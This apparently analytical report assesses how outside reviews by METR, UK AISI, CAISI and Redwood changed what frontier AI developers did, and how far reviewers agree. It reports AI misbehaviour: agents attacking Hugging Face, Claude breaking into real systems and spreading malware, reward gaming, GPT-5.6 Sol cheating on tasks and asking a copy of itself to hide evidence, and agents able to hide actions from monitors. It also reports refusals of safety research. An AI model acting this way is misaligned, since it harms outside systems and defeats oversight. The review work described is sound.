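The institutes also know each other's methods, which makes shared blind spots more likely. They had already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

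Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and UK AISI confirmed the collaborations but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Relying on developers' own accounts probably makes them look more responsive than they are, because a developer is unlikely to publicize a finding it ignored.

### Changes to documents

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly changed what the company writes about its models. Anthropic argues in the reports that a given model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it shows METR some evidence that the public can't see.

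In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but considered several supporting claims weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and thought the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to resemble it.

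A second review went worse for Anthropic. The company had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest option was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

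METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR removed one significant and one minor objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the 16 staff. Four significant and three minor objections remained, including one about the survey's crude answer options. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

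METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible sign of it automating a dangerous field. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have had that evidence. The review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, and didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

In these reviews, the first reviewer was inside the company. When METR reviewed a similar report in 2025, it received a draft review of the same report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR could therefore concentrate on what the team had missed, but reading the team's criticisms first may also have steered it towards the same problems. If Anthropic published both reviews, outsiders could see which objections only METR had raised.

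### Fixes that only the developer has checked

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report, and that Anthropic had since patched some of them.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the researchers had not verified the fixes.

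Patches for complicated systems often fail or cause new problems. If six patches each independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all six worked would be only 53%. The two researchers already know how to test for these faults, so they could probably find out whether the patches work in a return visit of a few days. If the patches do work, OpenAI's announcement would be evidence of safer systems as well as good intentions.

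The pilot also shows how hard it is to attribute changes to a review. It began about a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while the researchers were there. OpenAI says the findings helped strengthen the safeguards during that expansion, which seems plausible, but it presumably would have improved its monitoring after the attack anyway.

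METR and Redwood wrote a joint 61-page report for OpenAI but only a broad summary for the public, which appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended. Outsiders can't tell whether the two groups found the same faults, so they can't estimate what the second reviewer contributed in this case either.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

During the pilot, OpenAI also invited people from METR and Redwood to investigate the attack itself, initially for two days on site. After the team wrote a report and said what data was missing, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in total. The set of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says this greatly strengthened the results.

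The investigators' first findings led OpenAI to share more evidence. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the findings made OpenAI's agents safer. Their seven questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well safeguards worked or how OpenAI planned to fix the problem. They also couldn't run new tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

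OpenAI published its own account of the attack, informed in part by the outside investigation. Readers could compare the two accounts, but METR did not see OpenAI's before publication and did not check it. The Redwood researcher was working under contract to METR, so the outside account was a single team's work rather than two independent reviews.

The team also depended on OpenAI for much of the analysis, which it had GPT-5.6 Sol do because there was far too much material for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The team noticed errors but no lies, and acknowledged that it might have missed a lie. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, though three people probably couldn't have produced a complete one in six days. A second team would have added more by using a different company's model for the analysis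 than by using Sol again.

Outside reviews may also have helped companies other than the one reviewed. METR found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. Five days later, Anthropic published a list of practices for outside testers that included confirming each task has a solution. Anthropic had been removing broken training tasks since the spring, so it may have reached this conclusion without METR. But a published finding can prevent the same mistake at several companies, and a study of only the reviewed developer would miss that effect.

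### A fault found while preparing for a review

Anthropic found one serious incident before METR's review began. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic, staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for the review, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

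While putting together a complete set of transcripts for METR, someone at Anthropic noticed that the company's own search had used an incomplete one. This is the best evidence in these cases that expecting an outside review improves a company's own checks.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it thought Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic attributes the change to further analysis, and it has added pre-release tests for this behaviour. Knowing that METR was due to arrive may have had some influence, but there's no direct evidence of that.

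METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. These terms give METR more freedom than OpenAI gives Apollo under the November agreements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the investigation as under way in October. METR had apparently not published any findings by mid-November, so it's too early to say what the investigation changed.

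### What came before the bigger changes

Most of the largest changes of 2026 did not follow a review. The table lists them alongside the review cases. Most of the information comes from the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The information on OpenAI's two September decisions comes from news reports by Press Trust of India on the pause and by Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, on the shelved model.

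| Change | When | What came first | Part played by outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fixes two faults in ChatGPT Agent | Summer 2025 | CAISI's findings | Direct |
| OpenAI strengthens its biological safeguards | May–August 2025 | More than a dozen UK AISI reports | Direct, with retesting |
| Anthropic patches and restructures its filters | By September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI findings | Direct, but the credit is not divided |
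| Anthropic discards three days of training on Mythos Preview | February 2026 | Its staff saw the model gaming its rewards | None reported |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month | April 2026 | Its own checks couldn't keep up with new tasks | None reported |
| OpenAI patches its agent monitoring | Summer 2026 | METR and Redwood's findings; the Hugging Face attack | Direct, but the attack may have caused some of the work |
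| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Investigators were on site, but fixes were outside their remit |
| Anthropic pauses risky tests and training | August 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure, then incidents involving Claude | UK AISI reported one of the incidents |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again | September 2026 | An agent got past an internet filter | None reported |
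| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Poor results in internal safety tests | None reported |

Anthropic's pauses are the hardest to classify. Anthropic found some of the incidents itself, but UK AISI also reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. An outside evaluator therefore contributed to the alarm, though by reporting an incident in its own test rather than a fault found in a planned inspection. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August.

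The companies also faced political pressure. An open letter had called for a government mechanism to slow frontier AI if necessary, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The incidents are the more obvious explanation, because each company paused the kind of work in which its models had misbehaved. But the letter may have made the pauses easier to announce, since a company that stops training loses less if its main rival is stopping too.

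OpenAI invited METR to investigate because of the attack, so treating everything OpenAI did after METR arrived as an effect of the investigation would credit METR with effects of the attack. A review deserves more credit when it finds a fault the developer didn't know about and the developer then fixes it. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent meets this standard, but the August pauses don't.

A review deserves credit only for changes that would have happened later, or not at all, without it. Suppose UK AISI reported 12 faults that OpenAI then fixed, and OpenAI's own testers would eventually have found seven of them. UK AISI would be responsible for the other five fixes and for the seven happening sooner. The benefit of earlier fixes is easy to overlook but could be large, because a fault in a popular product can do a lot of harm in a few months.

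Incidents are not necessarily a better way to improve safety, since a developer learns from them only after someone has been harmed. Unsurprisingly, an attack on another company gets more of management's attention than a METR report. These reviewers also had no power to order a pause. Comparing the size of the changes therefore partly measures authority, and is a weaker guide to how good the reviewers were.

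METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside OpenAI and three other developers, but it didn't prevent the attack about four months later. The attack shows how quickly a review can go out of date. It is weak evidence about the quality of METR's work, because METR assessed the most capable models of February and March, and the internal model mainly responsible for the attack may not have existed yet.

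### Findings that are disputed or come too late

METR published a review of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, it had examined how fast the company's models were improving and how much of this was due to AI helping with the research. It had internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

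Anthropic had published a lower estimate of 1.7 times, measured by an index of benchmark scores. METR's corresponding figure was 1.9, mainly because it included newer models that the public hadn't seen. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

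What Anthropic has to do about METR's findings depends on its own safety framework, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the review, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). When the review came out, Anthropic had not said whether it agreed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its framework, along with new safety steps (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

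So far there is only a finding and a promise. If Anthropic announces new safeguards, it will be hard to tell whether METR's review caused them, because Anthropic commissioned the review expecting progress to accelerate and may already have been planning them. A correction to the August risk report would be a good sign of METR's influence, since Anthropic would have had little reason to make one on its own.

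A second reviewer would also struggle to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the risk METR is worried about. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms.

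Reviewers can also lack access before release, when their findings would be most useful. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. Only selected American organisations could use the model at first, which may fully explain the decision, although it also came a month after UK AISI reported the incident. The institute can still find faults after release, but the first users will already have been exposed to them. A year earlier, Anthropic had praised UK AISI's repeated testing and encouraged other developers to do the same, so even a productive voluntary review can end without anyone having to justify ending it.

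### What reviews cost the developer

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists three main drawbacks of letting an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework: expense, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of leaking information. The recent cases include examples of all three.

Outside reviews seem to take modest amounts of money and staff time for companies of this size. The Hugging Face investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models, which probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide. OpenAI staff accompanied the monitoring pilot's two researchers while they were on site. During the tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI met UK AISI roughly once a week and built special versions of its systems for the team. Anthropic was in daily contact with the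 government institutes at critical times.

Staff time may matter more than money, because the people who can explain an incident to investigators are often also trying to fix it. If nine researchers each spent two full days with METR, that would take 18 working days during what METR called an unusually busy period. When several reviewers examine the same event, they could interview these people together or share transcripts. The reviewers would lose some independence, but engineers wouldn't have to repeat the same explanations.

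Acting on what a company learns can take far more staff time and effort than being reviewed. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this after concluding on its own that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. None of the cases here includes clear evidence that an outside review delayed a release. That may be because reviews take little time and effort, or because developers don't let them delay releases.

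The harm to a company's reputation is easier to see. METR's November report led to headlines contrasting Anthropic's acceleration with its chief executive's calls to slow down, in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR says the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

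Reviewers can also leak secrets or cause accidents. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents it had earlier that year, including one in March in which attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

All four incidents Anthropic investigated took place in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In one, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic now asks anyone testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests, monitor them in real time and state clearly what the model may access. These precautions will make evaluations slower and more expensive, but without them, more tests would cause the dangerous behaviour they are meant to detect.

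### What experts believe

Experts were enthusiastic about outside assessment before there were many cases to judge it by. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that labs should have third-party audits of their models. However, respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements, so the survey is better evidence of experts' general support for safety measures than of the particular value of audits.

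A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked more directly which measures work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues had 76 experts in AI safety and several areas of risk judge 27 measures. Outside audits before release ranked in the top three, along with risk assessments before release and sharing information about incidents. In each of the four risk areas, over 60% of experts agreed that these measures would be effective.

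These results concern having an outside audit at all, and provide little evidence about adding a second. They also reflect what experts expected audits to do. Many of the experts probably had in mind an auditor who had good access and enough time, and whose findings the developer would act on. UK AISI's work at OpenAI in 2025 came fairly close to this, but the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not.

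People can also badly misjudge their own work, and experts predicting the effect of audits they have never seen have even less evidence to go on. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled in speed. The two numbers measure different things, since a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

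## How far reviewers agree about the same system

In many apparent disagreements about AI developers, the two sides are measuring different things, as METR and Anthropic's staff were when they differed over productivity. Reviewers' judgments of a single test run are easier to compare, because several reviewers can score the same run and someone can then check who was right.

### Four scores for every test run

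Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, did this with 2,160 runs of AI customer service agents. In each run, an agent for an airline or a shop dealt with a simulated customer and could change records such as bookings. Some customers wanted things that the company's policy didn't allow, so the agent should have refused. Im scored every run in four ways:

- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a known correct answer.
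- A judge, which is another language model, reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- A second judge does the same but also has the company's policy.
- A simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database when it should have, and left it alone when it shouldn't.

Native scoring and the first judge gave the same verdict on 56.2% of runs. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, but it was lenient and passed 92% of the runs that native scoring marked as failures. This matters because a company that deploys an agent usually has no list of correct answers, so it has to use something like the judge.

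To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the scores. The table shows how often each evaluator matched their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last row shows an evaluator that approves everything.

| Evaluator | Did the agent handle the task correctly? | Did it follow the policy? | Was it right to change the database, or not to? |
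|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Always "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The judge did barely better than approving everything, and on policy nothing did better than that baseline. These estimates have margins of error of around ten points, so the small differences mean little.

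The most worrying misses were 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The conversations ended politely, and both judges passed all 11 runs. A stronger model used as the judge passed six of them. It caught all 11 when it was given the policy, but it also failed most of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

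Native scoring and the simple rule also caught all 11. The rule's result is less impressive because Im counted only changes made when the task called for none, which is what the rule checks. It would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking. In 53 runs overall, the human labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Native scoring failed 40 of these runs, the rule failed 24, and the judges failed between six and nine.

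### Agreeing by luck

The two human labellers also disagreed with each other about whether the agent had followed the policy. They gave the same answer for 65% of the runs. They then met, settled on a clearer criterion and labelled the runs again separately, which raised agreement to 74%.

It is hard to know whether 74% is good. Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has looked at anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

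kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Im's figures for native scoring and the first judge give this table:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Native scoring failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

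Native scoring passed 53.4% of the runs and the judge passed 95.6%. They agreed on 56.2% of the runs, only slightly more than the 53.1% expected if the judge had assigned the same number of passes at random (51.0% where both pass the run and 2.1% where both fail it). The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.562 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531), or about 0.07.

The human labellers' kappa on policy was 0.31 even after their meeting. Both had become more likely to label a run compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

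Raw agreement is especially misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two evaluators each flag five models out of 100 as dangerous, but only one model is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 models, but both flagged only one of the nine that either considered dangerous, and their kappa is about 0.16.

### Judges that mark their own work

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safest. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, to respond. A safe response would point out the missing information or ask for it instead of giving confident advice. The same four models then judged all the responses, including their own.

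GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own responses appropriate, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated 64% of them appropriate. Claude Opus 4.8's approval rate varied much less, between 90% and 94% depending on the judge. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge. When Afrasyab scored each model using only the other three companies' judges, GPT-5.5 fell to third, just ahead of Gemini.

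GPT-5.5 judged all the models' responses more leniently than the other judges did, which explains part of the gap. After correcting for this, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own responses by about ten percentage points, though with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Across all four models, the evidence that judges favour their own company's model is somewhat stronger.

Two independent doctors also rated 50 of the responses without knowing which model wrote them. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84% of the same responses. Every judge was more lenient than the stricter doctor, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other doctor.

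Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. All four judges approved 31 of the responses, but the stricter doctor rejected about a quarter of those, so treating the four approvals as independent evidence would have led to overconfidence. The two doctors agreed on 74% of the responses, the same share as Im's labellers on policy, but their kappa was higher, at 0.47, because their verdicts were more evenly mixed and less of their agreement could have been due to chance.

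Some of the disagreement between judges came from badly posed prompts. Afrasyab's automatic cuts often left a prompt that a model could still answer, or removed part of a request to rewrite a document. The judges were unanimous on 88% of responses where important information was missing, 65% where the question was still answerable, and 56% where the task was administrative. They may have disagreed about what counted as a good response to a strange prompt.

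Model judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a test of whether four Claude models would sabotage work. A model graded the results first and flagged some cases of unprompted sabotage, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

### Eleven hours or 270

Even a single reviewer can reach very different results from one set of runs. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

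METR worked out the time horizon under three rules for dealing with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Because METR excluded the cheating, it also had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

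The choice of rule also changes Sol's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, but would be far ahead of both at 270 hours. Transformer argues that a gap this large is a reason to question the measurement itself.

Two evaluators could therefore have published 11 and 270 from the same data without either making a mistake. The higher figure would describe what Sol can get past a scoring program, and the lower one what it achieves within the rules. Neither shows how well Sol could do if it didn't cheat, since it might have been able to do the tasks properly where it took shortcuts.

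METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI. This seems reasonable, but a reviewer who didn't trust OpenAI's results would have had much less evidence.

### Testing the same model together

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They ran Anthropic's tests for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to avoid being shut down, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. Overall, they found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned at least as well as Anthropic's models. A competitor has little reason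 to be generous, so this result is more convincing than it would have been from OpenAI.

We can't learn much from Anthropic's and OpenAI's results about how far the two companies agree, because each used its own tests. If Anthropic found that a model flattered users and OpenAI had never tested for flattery, there would be no OpenAI result to compare. To measure agreement, both companies would have to run the same tests on the same model without seeing each other's results.

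The international network of government AI institutes has also held joint testing exercises, mainly to improve its members' methods. Joint government tests are less useful for measuring agreement when two institutes plan a test together, discuss the results and publish one report, as the American and British institutes did for o1, because readers can't see where they first disagreed. Each institute could easily record its own verdict before the discussion, and the report could list any changes.

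UK AISI and Anthropic looked at the same behaviour separately, which allows a more natural comparison. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage but found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety-related research. In a passage quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had seen many refusals from earlier models, but said they had not been a significant obstacle in its own research.

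UK AISI and Anthropic could easily both be right about how often the model refuses. A model may refuse to help with an experiment that looks like an attempt to build something dangerous but fix the code for a routine one, so the refusal rate depends on which the tester asks for. UK AISI's rate is useful for an institute that wants the model's help with testing, while Anthropic knows more about how often refusals hinder its own staff.

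### The same conclusion for different reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in more detail how far two reviewers agree, because METR graded the company's claims one by one. For each claim, METR assessed the presentation of the evidence and the quality of the reasoning, then stated whether it agreed. The table counts the agreement grades in the review of Opus 4.6 and in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Opus 4 and 4.1.

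| Report | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Counting grades weights every claim equally, which makes the second review look more favourable than it was. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Much of the other evidence in the report depends on that claim, because a model that could hide its goals might also have passed the tests that found nothing wrong. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

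Visible disagreement also depends on when a reviewer publishes. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report and answered questions, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant. Someone who saw only the published version would think the two organisations had agreed more from the start.

Answers from the developer don't always reduce disagreement, though. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without anyone noticing. It later told METR privately that the experiments had problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

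Anthropic published a third opinion on the 2025 report, a review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, alongside METR's review, and said that the team that wrote the report did not endorse every concern in either. A member of Anthropic's staff explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team disputed some of the framing and METR some of the details, but both agreed that the risk was very low. All three groups depended on Anthropic's data, and METR had read a draft of the internal review, so this is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

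METR's review of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research in a dangerous field is the clearest case of agreement for different reasons. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, which was mainly the staff survey. It agreed because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. Two organisations therefore endorse the conclusion, but there is only one good argument for it.

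Because Anthropic and METR had different reasons for their conclusions, they could disagree about the next model even if neither changes its standards. If Anthropic builds a more capable model and uses it only internally, the company can survey its staff again and may reach the same conclusion as before, but METR will have no record of public use to rely on.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had answered a narrower question than the one METR cared about. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the objection look fair.

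Anthropic's August 2026 report has no comparable set of grades. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have asked for an external review but had not done so when thezvi (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's November review disputed what the public version of the August report said about acceleration, but did not grade its other claims individually.

### Two rankings of the same companies

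Ratings of whole companies leave even more room for disagreement, because raters have to decide what counts as safety and how much weight to give each part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%.

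Other ratings ranked those two companies in the opposite order. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

Most of the difference comes from what the raters looked at. SaferAI's team read only the companies' safety frameworks and scored them against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than frameworks. Google DeepMind's safety research and its reports on individual models can raise its score in a broad rating like the Index, but SaferAI's rating doesn't count them.

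Meta's written framework did fairly well. It describes how particular disasters might happen and makes more detailed commitments than Google DeepMind's to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework uses more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down because they commit the company to little.

SaferAI's weights matter too, at least when the scores are this close. It divides its criteria into four groups and gives each a quarter of the total:

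| Group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 12% |

If the treatment of risks counted for 40% and each of the other groups for 20%, Google DeepMind would lead 21.8% to 21.0%. Either set of weights is defensible. Treating risks is the part that directly prevents harm, but a company can't treat a risk it hasn't identified.

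It is also unclear how closely SaferAI's own raters agreed. One researcher assessed each criterion first, two others reviewed the assessment, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, which would let an outsider repeat the exercise. An outside rating of G42, an Emirati company that came third, would be especially interesting because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

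Averaging the two organisations' ratings would make a company that scores well for its promises and badly for its conduct look the same as one that scores in the middle for both. A company's conduct can fall short of its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Which disagreements are real

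Most of these disagreements get smaller, or disappear, once each reviewer states exactly what it reviewed and how. The table sorts them by cause.

| Cause | Example | What remains once the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.5 | No conflict with a different result for the released version |
| Access | METR dropped some objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately | Usually nothing, if both sides can see the answers |
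| Question | SaferAI rates written commitments, while the AI Safety Index also rates conduct | No conflict |
| Effort | Two evaluators make different numbers of attempts to break a safeguard | No conflict if both report the number |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11 hours or over 270 | Little conflict, but Sol's ability without cheating is still unknown |
| Threshold for concern | One doctor approved 52% of responses and another 70% | A real conflict about what is acceptable |
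| Weight of evidence | METR doubts that Anthropic's tests would expose hidden goals | A real conflict about the facts |

Models change so often that it is easy to miss when two reviewers have assessed different versions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a favorable review in June and an unfavorable one in August may both be accurate. Version differences also explain most of the small gap between Anthropic's and METR's benchmark-based estimates of Anthropic's acceleration.

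Reviewers' findings can depend heavily on how much effort they put in. Suppose an attack on a safeguard works 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. An evaluator who tries once will probably report that the safeguard held, while one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and note that organisations differ in how many attempts they allow, which attackers they have in mind and what they use as a judge. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell a disagreement from noise. Common reporting rules would help a lot with these problems.

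More testing won't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers might agree that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but one might call this very low while the other considers it intolerable. Bank examiners may rate management differently for a similar reason.

Reviewers can also disagree about what a fact means. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR learned that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had caught and reported the incident, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. Another reviewer might reasonably conclude from the same incident that the model isn't fit for use. METR also said that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, but another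 reviewer could take the same decline as a sign that the models were safer.

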